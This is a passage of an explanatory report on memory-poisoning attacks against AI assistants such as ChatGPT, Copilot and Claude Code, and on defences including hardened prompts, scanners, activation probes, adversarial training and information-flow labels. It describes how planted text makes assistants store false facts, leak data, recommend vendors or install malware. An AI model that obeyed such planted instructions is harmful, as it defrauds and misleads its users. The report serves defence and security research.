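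This arrangement is more flexible than SpAIware's because the attacker could presumably change the orders by sending another email with the same subject, without changing the memory entry. ChatGPT then leaked the data one character at a time, using the method described earlier. Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice, which didn't require leaking any data. Radware reported the flaws in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. As with SpAIware, Radware didn't specify whether it tested a consumer or enterprise plan.

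### Why a new password does not remove the memory

CoSnitch, which Varonis published in August 2026, combined three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer product. Two resembled Reprompt: a link that ran the attacker's prompt as soon as it opened, and a way to send the results out in a web request. The third, according to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), let hidden text in a web page save an instruction to Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The user still got a normal summary. In one of Varonis' examples, the saved instruction led Copilot to say that a known software flaw posed no risk.

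Changing the password and signing out all devices, the usual response to a suspected hack, does not remove the false entry. Those steps cancel the credentials an intruder has used to log in, but the attacker in this case never logged in. The entry is text in the victim's own memory store and is attached to the account rather than to a password, session or device, so Copilot loads it along with the genuine entries when the victim signs in again. Varonis calls the entry permanent, meaning that it doesn't expire, but the user can still delete it in the memory settings if she thinks to look there.

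Varonis reported CoSnitch, which let web pages write to Copilot's memory, in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists CoSnitch as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and notes that Microsoft made the change on its own servers. Rehberger had already found that an uploaded file could write to the consumer Copilot's memory. Microsoft reported that flaw as fixed on 6 December 2025, at about the time Varonis reported CoSnitch.

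CoSnitch targets a consumer product, so Varonis exaggerates in describing it as an attack that takes data from enterprises. However, an employee who connects work mail to a personal Copilot account would expose the company too.

### Memory files on a programmer's computer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, keeps memory in ordinary text files called MEMORY.md on the user's computer. Cisco found that a program running on that computer could rewrite these files.

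The attack began when a programmer asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar code repository. Claude Code offered to install the packages the repository needed, and the programmer agreed. One package contained a script that ran during installation and overwrote the memory files of all the programmer's projects. The script also changed the settings so that a command added text to the context before every prompt, and it altered the computer's start-up settings to switch memory back on if the programmer had switched it off.

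In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it. Cisco then planted false security rules. When asked where to keep a secret key for an outside service, the poisoned assistant recommended, without any warning, writing it into the source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

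From version 2.1.50, Anthropic no longer puts user memories in the system prompt, so they have less authority over the model. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix for the route Cisco had found. But a script can still edit the files. Anthropic considers programs running as the user trusted to do so, and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install.

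That position is reasonable because, as with MemoryGraft, an attacker whose code is already running could steal the key directly. But memory lets the attack persist in a form that is easy to overlook. Deleting the package would not restore the old memory files, and a scan for malicious programs may ignore a text file of bad advice.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco warns that a poisoned memory can also reach other users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Cisco's published demonstration covers only one user's projects and sessions, so the spread to other users is still a prediction.

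### What the vendors changed

| Demonstration | Product | From report to fix | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware, 2024 | ChatGPT Mac app | June to September 2024 | Closed the image route; memory writes still possible |
| Delayed tool use, 2025 | Gemini Advanced (consumer) | No fix announced at publication | Rated likelihood and impact low |
| Bedrock, 2025 | Test agent on an enterprise platform | Not treated as a flaw | Recommended optional protections |
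| ZombieAgent, 2026 | ChatGPT, plan not specified | September to December 2025 | Fixed; method not described |
| Copirate, 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (enterprise) | October 2025 to March 2026 | Reported memory writes fixed, then closed the font route |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Coding assistant | Not stated | Removed user memories from the system prompt |
| CoSnitch, 2026 | Copilot Personal (consumer) | December 2025 to August 2026 | Fixed; method not described |

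Vendors have been more willing to fix leaks than false memories. In 2024, for example, Rehberger reported a planted memory to OpenAI, which declined to treat it as a security problem. OpenAI later fixed the app when a planted memory was used to send out data. An engineer can close the route through which data leaks, but to stop false memories, the product would have to determine whether the user wanted each entry. Users sometimes do want an assistant to remember what a document says.

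The descriptions of the fixes don't mention removing entries already in a user's memory, so an instruction planted before a fix could still be there. It would do nothing if it depended on a route the fix had closed, but a planted false fact would still affect the assistant's answers.

### Promotion through "Summarize with AI" links

Microsoft's security researchers published the clearest evidence of real use in February 2026, in a study of "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The button uses the same feature as Reprompt, a link that opens an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude with a prompt already filled in. Some companies had added a sentence to that prompt asking the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them first.

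Suppose the purchasing manager reads an article on a box manufacturer's website and clicks the button to summarize it. She gets her summary, but her assistant may also save a note that the manufacturer is the leading authority on packaging, and bring this up when she asks it to compare suppliers a month later.

Microsoft found the cases by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days it identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in fields that included finance, health and legal services. One sold security products. Most of the published examples ask the assistant to treat a site as an authority, while the most aggressive insert whole paragraphs of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons, which are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

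These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people received or clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any recommendation changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. In a demonstration, an assistant saved a fictional website to its memories, so storage was possible on at least one product. The study's story about a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor recommended by a poisoned assistant is hypothetical. Microsoft's search queries for defenders find links that may have poisoned a memory, but do not examine the memory itself.

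In the sleeper study by Pulipaka and colleagues, models often followed false memories in related conversations, which suggests that such an entry would influence an assistant that saved it. The study does not show how often a click leads to a stored entry.

Microsoft concludes that the technique is already widespread, but 31 companies is limited evidence for that, especially since the study doesn't say how many links it examined. The true number of companies is almost certainly higher, because a search of email misses links that people click on websites but never receive by email. Microsoft sells both the assistant and the security tools it recommends for finding these links, but the prompts it quotes leave little doubt about the intent.

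### Instruction files and malware

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. Programmers use AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents how to work on a project, for example which tests to run. This one was in the Downloads folder and looked like engineering notes. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, it contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package and steal session tokens, which keep a user signed in.

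Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any serious damage. It could not determine how the file arrived, but assumes that a compromised website made the browser download it. The researchers then reproduced the attack with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They see no bug for either vendor to patch, since both agents are supposed to follow these files.

This persistent instruction comes from a file that a person or program puts in a folder, not from memory the assistant wrote. The agent reads the file when it works in that folder. The text reaches the context without passing through the write function $W$ defined earlier, so a check on what the assistant saves would miss it. The file affects only work in its folder, and its effect ends when someone deletes it, unless the agent has already installed something. A poisoned memory in ChatGPT or Copilot has a wider reach because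 it belongs to the account and can turn up in unrelated tasks on any device. Cisco's attack on Claude Code falls between the two, because it used an outside script to alter files that the assistant normally writes itself.

Criminals have also targeted the settings of coding assistants. The security company Tenable analysed Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public collections of software packages. The worm searches a programmer's computer for the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and other assistants, and adds a command that runs the malware whenever a coding session starts. The malware thus persists through the assistant, again without planting a false memory. These attackers would need to change their method only slightly to rewrite memory files as Cisco did.

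### What a shortage of reports can prove

According to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, mainly researchers demonstrate memory poisoning, and attackers do not yet use it broadly. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes him in November 2026. He also warns that an assistant may recall a planted fact or instruction and act on it weeks later.

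Counting incidents from public databases can overstate the number of real attacks. The OECD's entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), whose text is labelled as AI-generated, states that data theft had already occurred. Radware, which discovered the vulnerability, described only demonstrations in its own report.

Kasabji's assessment is plausible because criminals have simpler ways to steal data and money, but the lack of reported cases is weak evidence for it. A victim of memory poisoning sees an ordinary answer with a wrong recommendation or account number, and by then the email or page that planted the error may be weeks old. A company's audit log would not help with Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it does not record memory changes. Rehberger's deletion attack suggests that an attacker could remove the false memory afterwards, and a user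 who finds a strange entry may well delete it without telling anyone.

The same problem affects statements that a flaw has not been exploited. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch, but it also says that the memory write leaves nothing for security software to flag. If so, Varonis could have missed a good number of attacks. The attempts in Microsoft's study were easier to detect because the companies responsible had put their requests in readable links. Microsoft's method would not find a false fact in a supplier's PDF.

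Many attacks could occur without any becoming public, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, 20 attacks would all go unreported 36% of the time, and 100 attacks less than 1% of the time. If the chance were only 1%, 100 attacks would all go unreported 37% of the time. The chance surely depends on the harm. A company that pays a fraudster's account will eventually hear from the unpaid supplier and investigate, although it may blame a forged email and never check the assistant's memory. If the assistant has instead learned to prefer one vendor, the company may see no reason to investigate.

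## Filters, hardened prompts and trained resistance

Victims rarely notice a false memory, so the best time to stop one is before the assistant obeys or stores the hostile text. A company can warn the model in the system prompt, mark outside text as untrusted, or scan documents before the model reads them. The developer can also monitor the model's internal activity or train it to ignore injected instructions. All of these methods stop some attacks in the laboratory, but they often do worse when the attacker has studied the defence or when the hostile text is a false statement with no instruction.

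### Warnings and markers

Pulipaka and colleagues tried several prompt defences against their sleeper attack in assistants where the model writes its own memories. The simplest was a short warning at the end of the system prompt. It told the model to treat instructions in documents as untrusted data, and not to update memory from a document alone unless the user confirmed it.

They also used a program called GEPA to improve the warning. GEPA tests a version, gives a language model examples of where that version failed, and prompts the model to write a better one. The final warning, about 2,000 characters long, allows a memory write only when the user requests it in their own typed message. It also describes the usual form of the attack, in which a document ends with a request to save something, written as if the user had typed it.

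In spotlighting, the software marks an untrusted document by putting a label before and after it and adding a reminder that everything between the labels is data. This gives the model a hint about where the text came from, but the defense depends on the model using that hint.

The table shows the injection rates for behaviour goals under the standard attack and under an adaptive attack that the researchers optimised with access to the defended prompt. Without a defence, the standard attack's rates ranged from 64.2% to 99.8%.

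| Model | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Markers | Plain warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
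| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

(For DeepSeek with the optimised warning, the study's text gives 21.8% under the adaptive attack, but its tables give 25.2%, which is the figure above.)

The same words had different effects on different models. The plain warning cut Gemini's injection rate from 88.6% to zero but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Markers worked on GPT-5.5 but mostly failed on GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company. A company therefore has to test a hardened prompt on the model it uses, and retest it when the vendor changes that model.

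The optimised warning did best against the standard attack, but it lost much of its effect on Kimi and DeepSeek once the attack had adapted. During development, an early version had similarly gone from handling about 22 of 24 test cases correctly to only 6 of 24 when the researchers switched to a stronger attack. Further optimisation brought it to 24 of 24 before they tested the adaptive attack.

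A 15.2% success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can send more than one document. If ten emails each had an independent 15.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 81% of the time. With a 1.2% chance each, that figure would be 11%. The real figures would probably be lower, because emails built from the same template would tend to succeed or fail together.

The adaptive attack was sometimes weaker than the standard one, for example against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain warning. Its results are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, and the higher figure in each cell is safer for planning. Pulipaka and colleagues report no results for the optimised warning combined with markers, although that combination looks the most promising for GPT-5.4.

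Neither warning seemed to interfere with ordinary use. In 840 trials where users directly asked the assistant to remember something, it wrote to memory in all but one, and a judge model found that the entry matched the request in 95.1%. But none of these requests came with a document. The purchasing manager might well ask her assistant to remember the payment details in a supplier's email. Both warnings allow this because she asked for it, so if the email is fraudulent, the assistant will store the fraudster's account details.

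### Scanners

A scanner is a separate model or program that checks a document for injected instructions before the main model reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on detecting such instructions and reporting where they began and ended. If the scanner locates the instructions correctly, the software can remove them and pass on the rest of the document.

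The best of them, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the hostile documents and none of the harmless ones. It located the passage in 95.5% to 98.5% of cases, though the start and end only had to match roughly. Smaller models were much worse. Gemma-4-E2B detected 70.6% of the hostile documents with behaviour goals and located the passage in only 34.2%.

These tests used 20 fixed templates, including well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules) and profile updates hidden in a web page's code. Pulipaka and colleagues do not report testing any attacks adapted to the scanner, so its near-perfect score is hard to compare with the results for the prompt defences.

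None of the five other defences Leong tested prevented any leaks in the seven models where the undefended attack reliably worked. Filters that checked only the user's message missed the hostile memo because it came from the document library. Another defence scanned the retrieved documents, including the memo, in all 360 tests, but it relied on a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, which never flagged the memo.

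The judge may have failed because of its size or because the memo reads like an ordinary compliance rule. Either way, a company that buys a filter should check that it inspects retrieved documents and tool results as well as what employees type.

### Why detectors miss plain facts

Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection defences against attacks from MPBench. They then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning and tested them again. The table's last two columns separate strong-signal attacks, such as explicit commands, from weak-signal ones, such as plausible facts and false precedents.

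| Detector | Hostile text flagged | Harmless text flagged | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
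| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as hostile text. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, did best and detected 67.7% of attacks overall. That figure depends on the mix of attacks, and the separate rates for strong-signal and weak-signal attacks imply that about 60% were strong-signal. Against an attacker who used only weak-signal text, the detection rate would fall to 42.5%.

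These detectors look for commands, and a plausible factual claim contains none. As with the false Wi-Fi page, the claim's wording can't show whether it is true. If a fraudulent notice gives a new bank account for a supplier, someone has to check the number with the supplier to expose the fraud. Training a detector on more hostile notices can't replace that check.

The retraining results fit this explanation. After retraining, PIGuard flagged far more weak-signal attacks, but it also flagged more harmless text and slightly fewer strong-signal attacks. Adapting PromptArmor made it a little worse. Detectors still caught over 40% of the weak-signal attacks in several cases, perhaps because some examples contained other clues, such as a strange web address.

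Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 documents, one of them hostile. At its original rates, PromptArmor would flag about 100 harmless documents and have a two-in-three chance of catching the hostile one. If employees have to review every flagged document, they will probably start approving them without reading them.

### Probes of the model's internal activity

A language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize activations that tend to occur when a document contains an injection, so it could catch an attack whose wording gets past a text filter.

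Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models, using 125 documents with and without injected requests to write to memory. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hostile document gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{hostile}}>s_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The best probes that read a single layer of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

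A probe with such a score can still miss many attacks, because the company has to keep false alarms rare. If the probe's scores for hostile and harmless documents followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half of the hostile documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With an AUROC of 0.99, it would catch about 83%.

The probes also detect hostile text whether or not the model follows it. For example, they worked very well on GPT-OSS-20B, although that model stored no false memories in the part of the study that examined it. This may be an advantage for a company, which could remove a flagged document before a more vulnerable model reads it.

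Running a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses GPT-5.5 or Claude through the vendor's service depends on the vendor to run one. It is also difficult to use a probe trained on one model with another. A simple method of aligning the two models' activations gave results close to chance, while a better one reached 0.74 to 0.85.

### Why more training attacks may not help

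Developers can also train a model to resist injections. They collect hostile texts that fool it, then train it to finish the user's task despite them. To get enough examples, they often train a second model by trial and error to write injections, rewarding it for each one that works.

In *PIPETTE* (2026), a laboratory study from November, He, Wang and colleagues found that training on a larger collection of attacks does not guarantee a more resistant agent. They ran two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and trained two small open-weight models on the attacks each generator had found. They then tested the models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, Slack, travel and banking work, using three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training.

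Each result below is the number of tasks out of 40 in which the most successful of the three attacks worked. "Imitation" means the model learned to copy the steps it had taken on clean versions of the tasks. "Reward" means it trained on the attacked tasks and received a reward when it finished the user's work without obeying the attacker. The last column uses attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own generator.

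| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B: reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B: imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer but produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because only one comparison shows a large gap (11 tasks against 19) and the others differ by one or two tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results cover known weak spots.

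The researchers attribute this to the generators repeating themselves. If claiming that the user's task is already finished fools the agent, the generator will be rewarded each time it reuses that trick. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied their variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

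PIPETTE tries to measure variety in the tricks themselves. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the software reduces these descriptions to a dictionary $D$ of basic strategies. A grader then scores how well the dictionary explains a new attack $d$, from 0 for an unfamiliar strategy to 1 for a known one. The generator receives an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi(d)\,\big(1-\mathrm{ES}(D,d)\big),$$

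where $\Phi(d)$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and $\mathrm{ES}$ is the grader's score. Rewording an old trick earns almost nothing, and neither does a new trick that fails.

By this measure, the collections from RL-Hammer and PISmith soon stopped explaining more of a set of unseen attacks, while PIPETTE's continued to improve. However, PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so its better results may not be due to variety. According to Help Net Security, the researchers have not compared the grader's scores with human judgments.

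In its second stage, PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest outside text tries to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on each token $y$ the agent writes, based on

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y\mid\text{told to follow it})}.$$

A token gets a positive value if the model would be more likely to write it when told which text to ignore. This method can show where a long task went wrong, unlike a single reward at the end.

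The researchers tested the complete system with two search programs that rewrote an injection up to about 250 times per task and learned from each failure. The stronger program succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of the 40 tasks, even though the model had already been trained to rank instructions by source. After the model received PIPETTE training, the program succeeded on four. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE reduced the program's successes from 28 tasks to two, compared with 12 for SecOPD, an earlier training method. The search programs had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so an attacker who knew the defence or made more attempts might do better.

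### The cost in unfinished work

An agent that does nothing resists every injection, so He and colleagues also measured how often the agent still finished the user's own task. The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B under five fixed attacks on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
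| Markers | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

When PromptGuard and PIGuard detect an injection, they discard the whole email or document, including whatever the user needed from it. Under an attack that imitates the markers separating parts of a conversation, PromptGuard let through 0.24% of injections, but the agent finished only 16.2% of its tasks. Anyone who can send such an email could therefore disrupt a company's work without stealing anything.

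MELON reruns the task with the user's request masked, to find actions that come from outside text. CaMeL plans actions from the user's request alone. Both can block legitimate steps that depend on what a document says, such as when an employee asks the assistant to follow an IT guide.

Training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B finished 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39 before. Some of its apparent resistance may come from completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

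### Training tests and stored memories

All of PIPETTE's results come from single sessions. As Dash and colleagues point out, AgentDojo checks whether hostile text hijacks the agent while that text is present. An agent could ignore the attacker's request, pass the test, and still save the request to memory for a later session.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemGhost emails on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content. The emails still planted a false memory in 49.07% of cases. When a developer publishes an injection score for a new model, a company whose assistant uses memory should therefore ask whether the testers inspected the memory store afterwards and ran a later session. The number of distinct techniques and the number of attempts per task matter more than the total number of attacks.

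### A-MemGuard and the majority problem

*A-MemGuard* (2025) leaves the main model unchanged and checks memories when the agent retrieves them. It works out what line of reasoning each of several related memories would lead to, and treats one that disagrees with the rest as suspicious. It then turns detected failures into "lessons", which it stores separately and consults before later actions. The paper reports that this cuts attack success by over 95% with little harm to ordinary work.

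Later tests are less favourable. *MAFIA* (2026), which presents a new memory attack, tested A-MemGuard's published checker on hospital records with GPT-5.4-mini. The checker flagged 72% to 81% of the attack's records when they were retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the legitimate ones. If an agent retrieved four legitimate records and each had an independent 45% chance of a false alarm, all four would pass 9% of the time. The test store contained 90 hostile records for each pair of patients, which may have raised the false-alarm rate.

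*SMSR* (2026) compared its own defence with a simplified version of A-MemGuard that answers each question with and without memory, and uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. The simplified A-MemGuard let through only 3.8% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for the paper's own method. But the questions concerned an invented company's policies, which the model could not know without memory, so the check always flagged the hostile answer. It would presumably reject genuine company policies for the same reason, which would make the memory system of little use.

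The check also assumes that most of the retrieved memories are true. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records, but fails against one that floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other. Once those entries are the majority, a true memory looks like the exception. An attacker may not even need to plant them all, because an agent that acts on a false memory often stores copies of it, as the MemoryDojo experiments found. (Both this paper and *SMSR* propose competing defences.)

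Checking entries at retrieval adds work to every search that uses memory. *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes a filter that examines each entry before storage. The filter takes about two milliseconds per entry and keeps rejected entries out of the store. The paper suggests combining both kinds of check but does not test A-MemGuard.

A new supplier is a harder case for A-MemGuard, because the assistant may have only one memory about the supplier's bank account. With no other memories to compare it to, the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the consensus check. If the purchasing manager took on the supplier last week and the fraudster's email arrived first, the false account number would reach the model unchecked.

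## Limiting what a compromised assistant can reach, and cleaning its memory

Warnings, scanners and trained resistance all let some hostile text through, so a company should also prepare for the purchasing manager's assistant to end up with a false memory. The damage then depends on what the assistant is allowed to do while that memory is in its context, how many repositories it can reach, and how soon someone finds and removes the memory.

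### Information-flow control

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI assistants in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each text two labels. The integrity label records whether the text comes from a trusted source or from one an outsider could have written to. The confidentiality label records who may read it.

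When the assistant combines several texts, the result gets the strictest label of each kind. A summary of a company contract and a stranger's email counts as untrusted, and only people who may read both originals may read it. Before the assistant uses a tool that could do harm, a policy engine checks the labels. The policy might forbid sending email to outside addresses while untrusted text is in the context. The engine is ordinary software that checks only the labels, so persuasive wording doesn't help an attack get past it.

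Costa and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to send her manager a summary of recent project emails. One of the emails tells the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. A filter might miss this. Information-flow control treats the email as untrusted because of where it came from, and prevents the assistant from sending anything to an outside address after reading it.

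Applied on its own, this rule would severely limit an assistant that reads mail, because one outside email would make the whole context untrusted. FIDES reduces the problem by hiding text from the main model. If a tool returns something that would change the context's label, the software stores it under a name and shows the model only the name. The model can still pass the hidden text to another tool, for instance to file an attachment. If the task depends on what the text says, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no, that can't hold a hostile paragraph.

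However, a bank account number also has a fixed format. If the main model requests the account number from a supplier's email, the second model can return a fraudster's number in the correct format. The number therefore has to keep its untrusted label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking work from the last section. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. When the researchers switched off the policy checks, practical attacks worked again, and the mechanism for hiding text reduced task completion by 6.3%. So the policy check provides the security, and hiding text recovers some of the work that the check would otherwise block. Both models are old now, but the policy check doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

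FIDES still can't do some tasks. It easily handles those where the same steps are right whatever the data says, such as forwarding the latest contract to the legal department. Completing "the tasks due today" in a to-do list is harder, because the assistant has to read the list to know what to do, and someone else may have written the items.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both systems implement the "Dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In the PIPETTE comparison in the last section, CaMeL stopped almost every attack but finished fewer of the user's tasks under attack than an undefended agent did.

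### Labels that last beyond the session

A label that lasts only for the current task doesn't protect later sessions from what the assistant stores in memory. If the assistant summarises an outside email into memory and saves only the text, without the label, the summary will appear in the next session with no sign that it came from outside.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, close this gap with four rules.

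1. A session becomes untrusted when the assistant reads the inbox or another outside source, or retrieves an untrusted memory.
2. It stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Every memory gets the label its session has at the time of writing.
4. In an untrusted session, no tool that sends data out will run.

A short proof shows that this stops a planted instruction. Suppose the instruction did cause the assistant to send something. By rule 4, the session must have been trusted. But the assistant stored the instruction after reading mail, so rules 1 to 3 marked it as untrusted, and retrieving it would have made the session untrusted, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that labels are never lost, and Das and colleagues exclude the case where an agent finds a way to write outside content into memory without its label.

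They tested the rules and three simpler defences in a laboratory email assistant. The hostile email planted an instruction to forward the user's message to the attacker when she later discussed something sensitive, such as her taxes. The attacks were adaptive, since a search program improved each email for up to 40 rounds against the defence it faced. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. "Search memory" stores conversations in short passages and retrieves the closest ones.

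| Defence | Attack success, search memory | Attack success, Mem0 | Average task success, search memory | Harmonic mean, search memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 10% | 89% | 70% |
| Store nothing once outside text has come in | 5% | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 20% | 89% | 88% |
| The four label rules | 0% | 0% | 71% | 0% |

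The last column is there because an average can hide a total failure. For seven types of task with success rates $u_1,\dots,u_7$, the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{7}{\sum_i 1/u_i},$$

which falls to zero if even one type never works. The label rules completely broke two of the seven types, both of which involve replying to email. (A third type also reads the inbox and sends a reply, and it is unclear why the rules did not break that one as well.) For an assistant whose main job is to read mail and answer it, 71% is a flattering number.

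Storing only what the user typed looks like the best compromise for such an assistant. The main drawback is that the assistant recalled its own earlier answers in 25% of tests instead of 95%. Das and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for work heavy in email, but for people who mostly want facts recalled, they prefer the rule against storing anything after outside text appears. The 5% of attacks that still worked may not have needed memory, since Gemini also leaked in 5% of runs with no persistent memory, possibly because it opened the hostile email again.

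### A false invoice address at three decisions

Suppose someone posing as the packaging supplier emails the purchasing manager and includes an instruction for her assistant to remember a new invoice address and bank account. A month later a genuine invoice arrives, and she asks the assistant to pay it.

The table compares the four rules, extended to treat payments like outgoing email, with a finer method from *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026). The method also specifies which sources may supply each detail of an action. For example, an outside note may appear in the context, but only a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user can determine who receives a payment.

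| Decision | Four label rules | Rule for each detail |
|---|---|---|
| Write: should the assistant store the new account? | Yes, marked as untrusted | Yes, marked as untrusted and linked to the email |
| Retrieval: may the entry enter the context? | Yes, but the whole session becomes untrusted | Yes, with its label attached |
| Payment: may the assistant pay this account? | No, and it can't make any other payment in this session | No. It pays the account on a trusted bill if it has one, and otherwise refuses or asks the manager |

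The finer rule, which checks each detail separately, lets more work continue. In a scripted test of 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted text, it let nine finish and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied. A rule applied to the whole context blocked all 13.

It needs a trusted bill, though. Ouyang and Hou used the benchmark's answer key, and suggest that a company could use invoices from a bank's interface or a list of approved contacts. Many invoices arrive by email, as the fraud does. The company's supplier register is a better authority, provided that the assistant can't edit it based on an email.

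A real supplier that changes banks meets the same refusal, and somebody then has to phone the supplier on a known number. That call is reasonable for a payment, and many finance departments already ask for it, but it would be absurd to require one for a change of meeting time.

None of these checks helps if the manager asks for the supplier's account number, gets the false one, and types it into the bank's website herself, because the assistant has only answered a question. The assistant should therefore display the label with its answer, to show her that the number came from an outside email and that nothing else supports it.

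### How a label gets lost in a summary

An attacker can try to remove the label by having the assistant rewrite the text. The assistant reads an outside document, summarises it, stores the summary, and later summarises that. The assistant wrote each new entry, so a system that checks only who wrote an entry will accept it.

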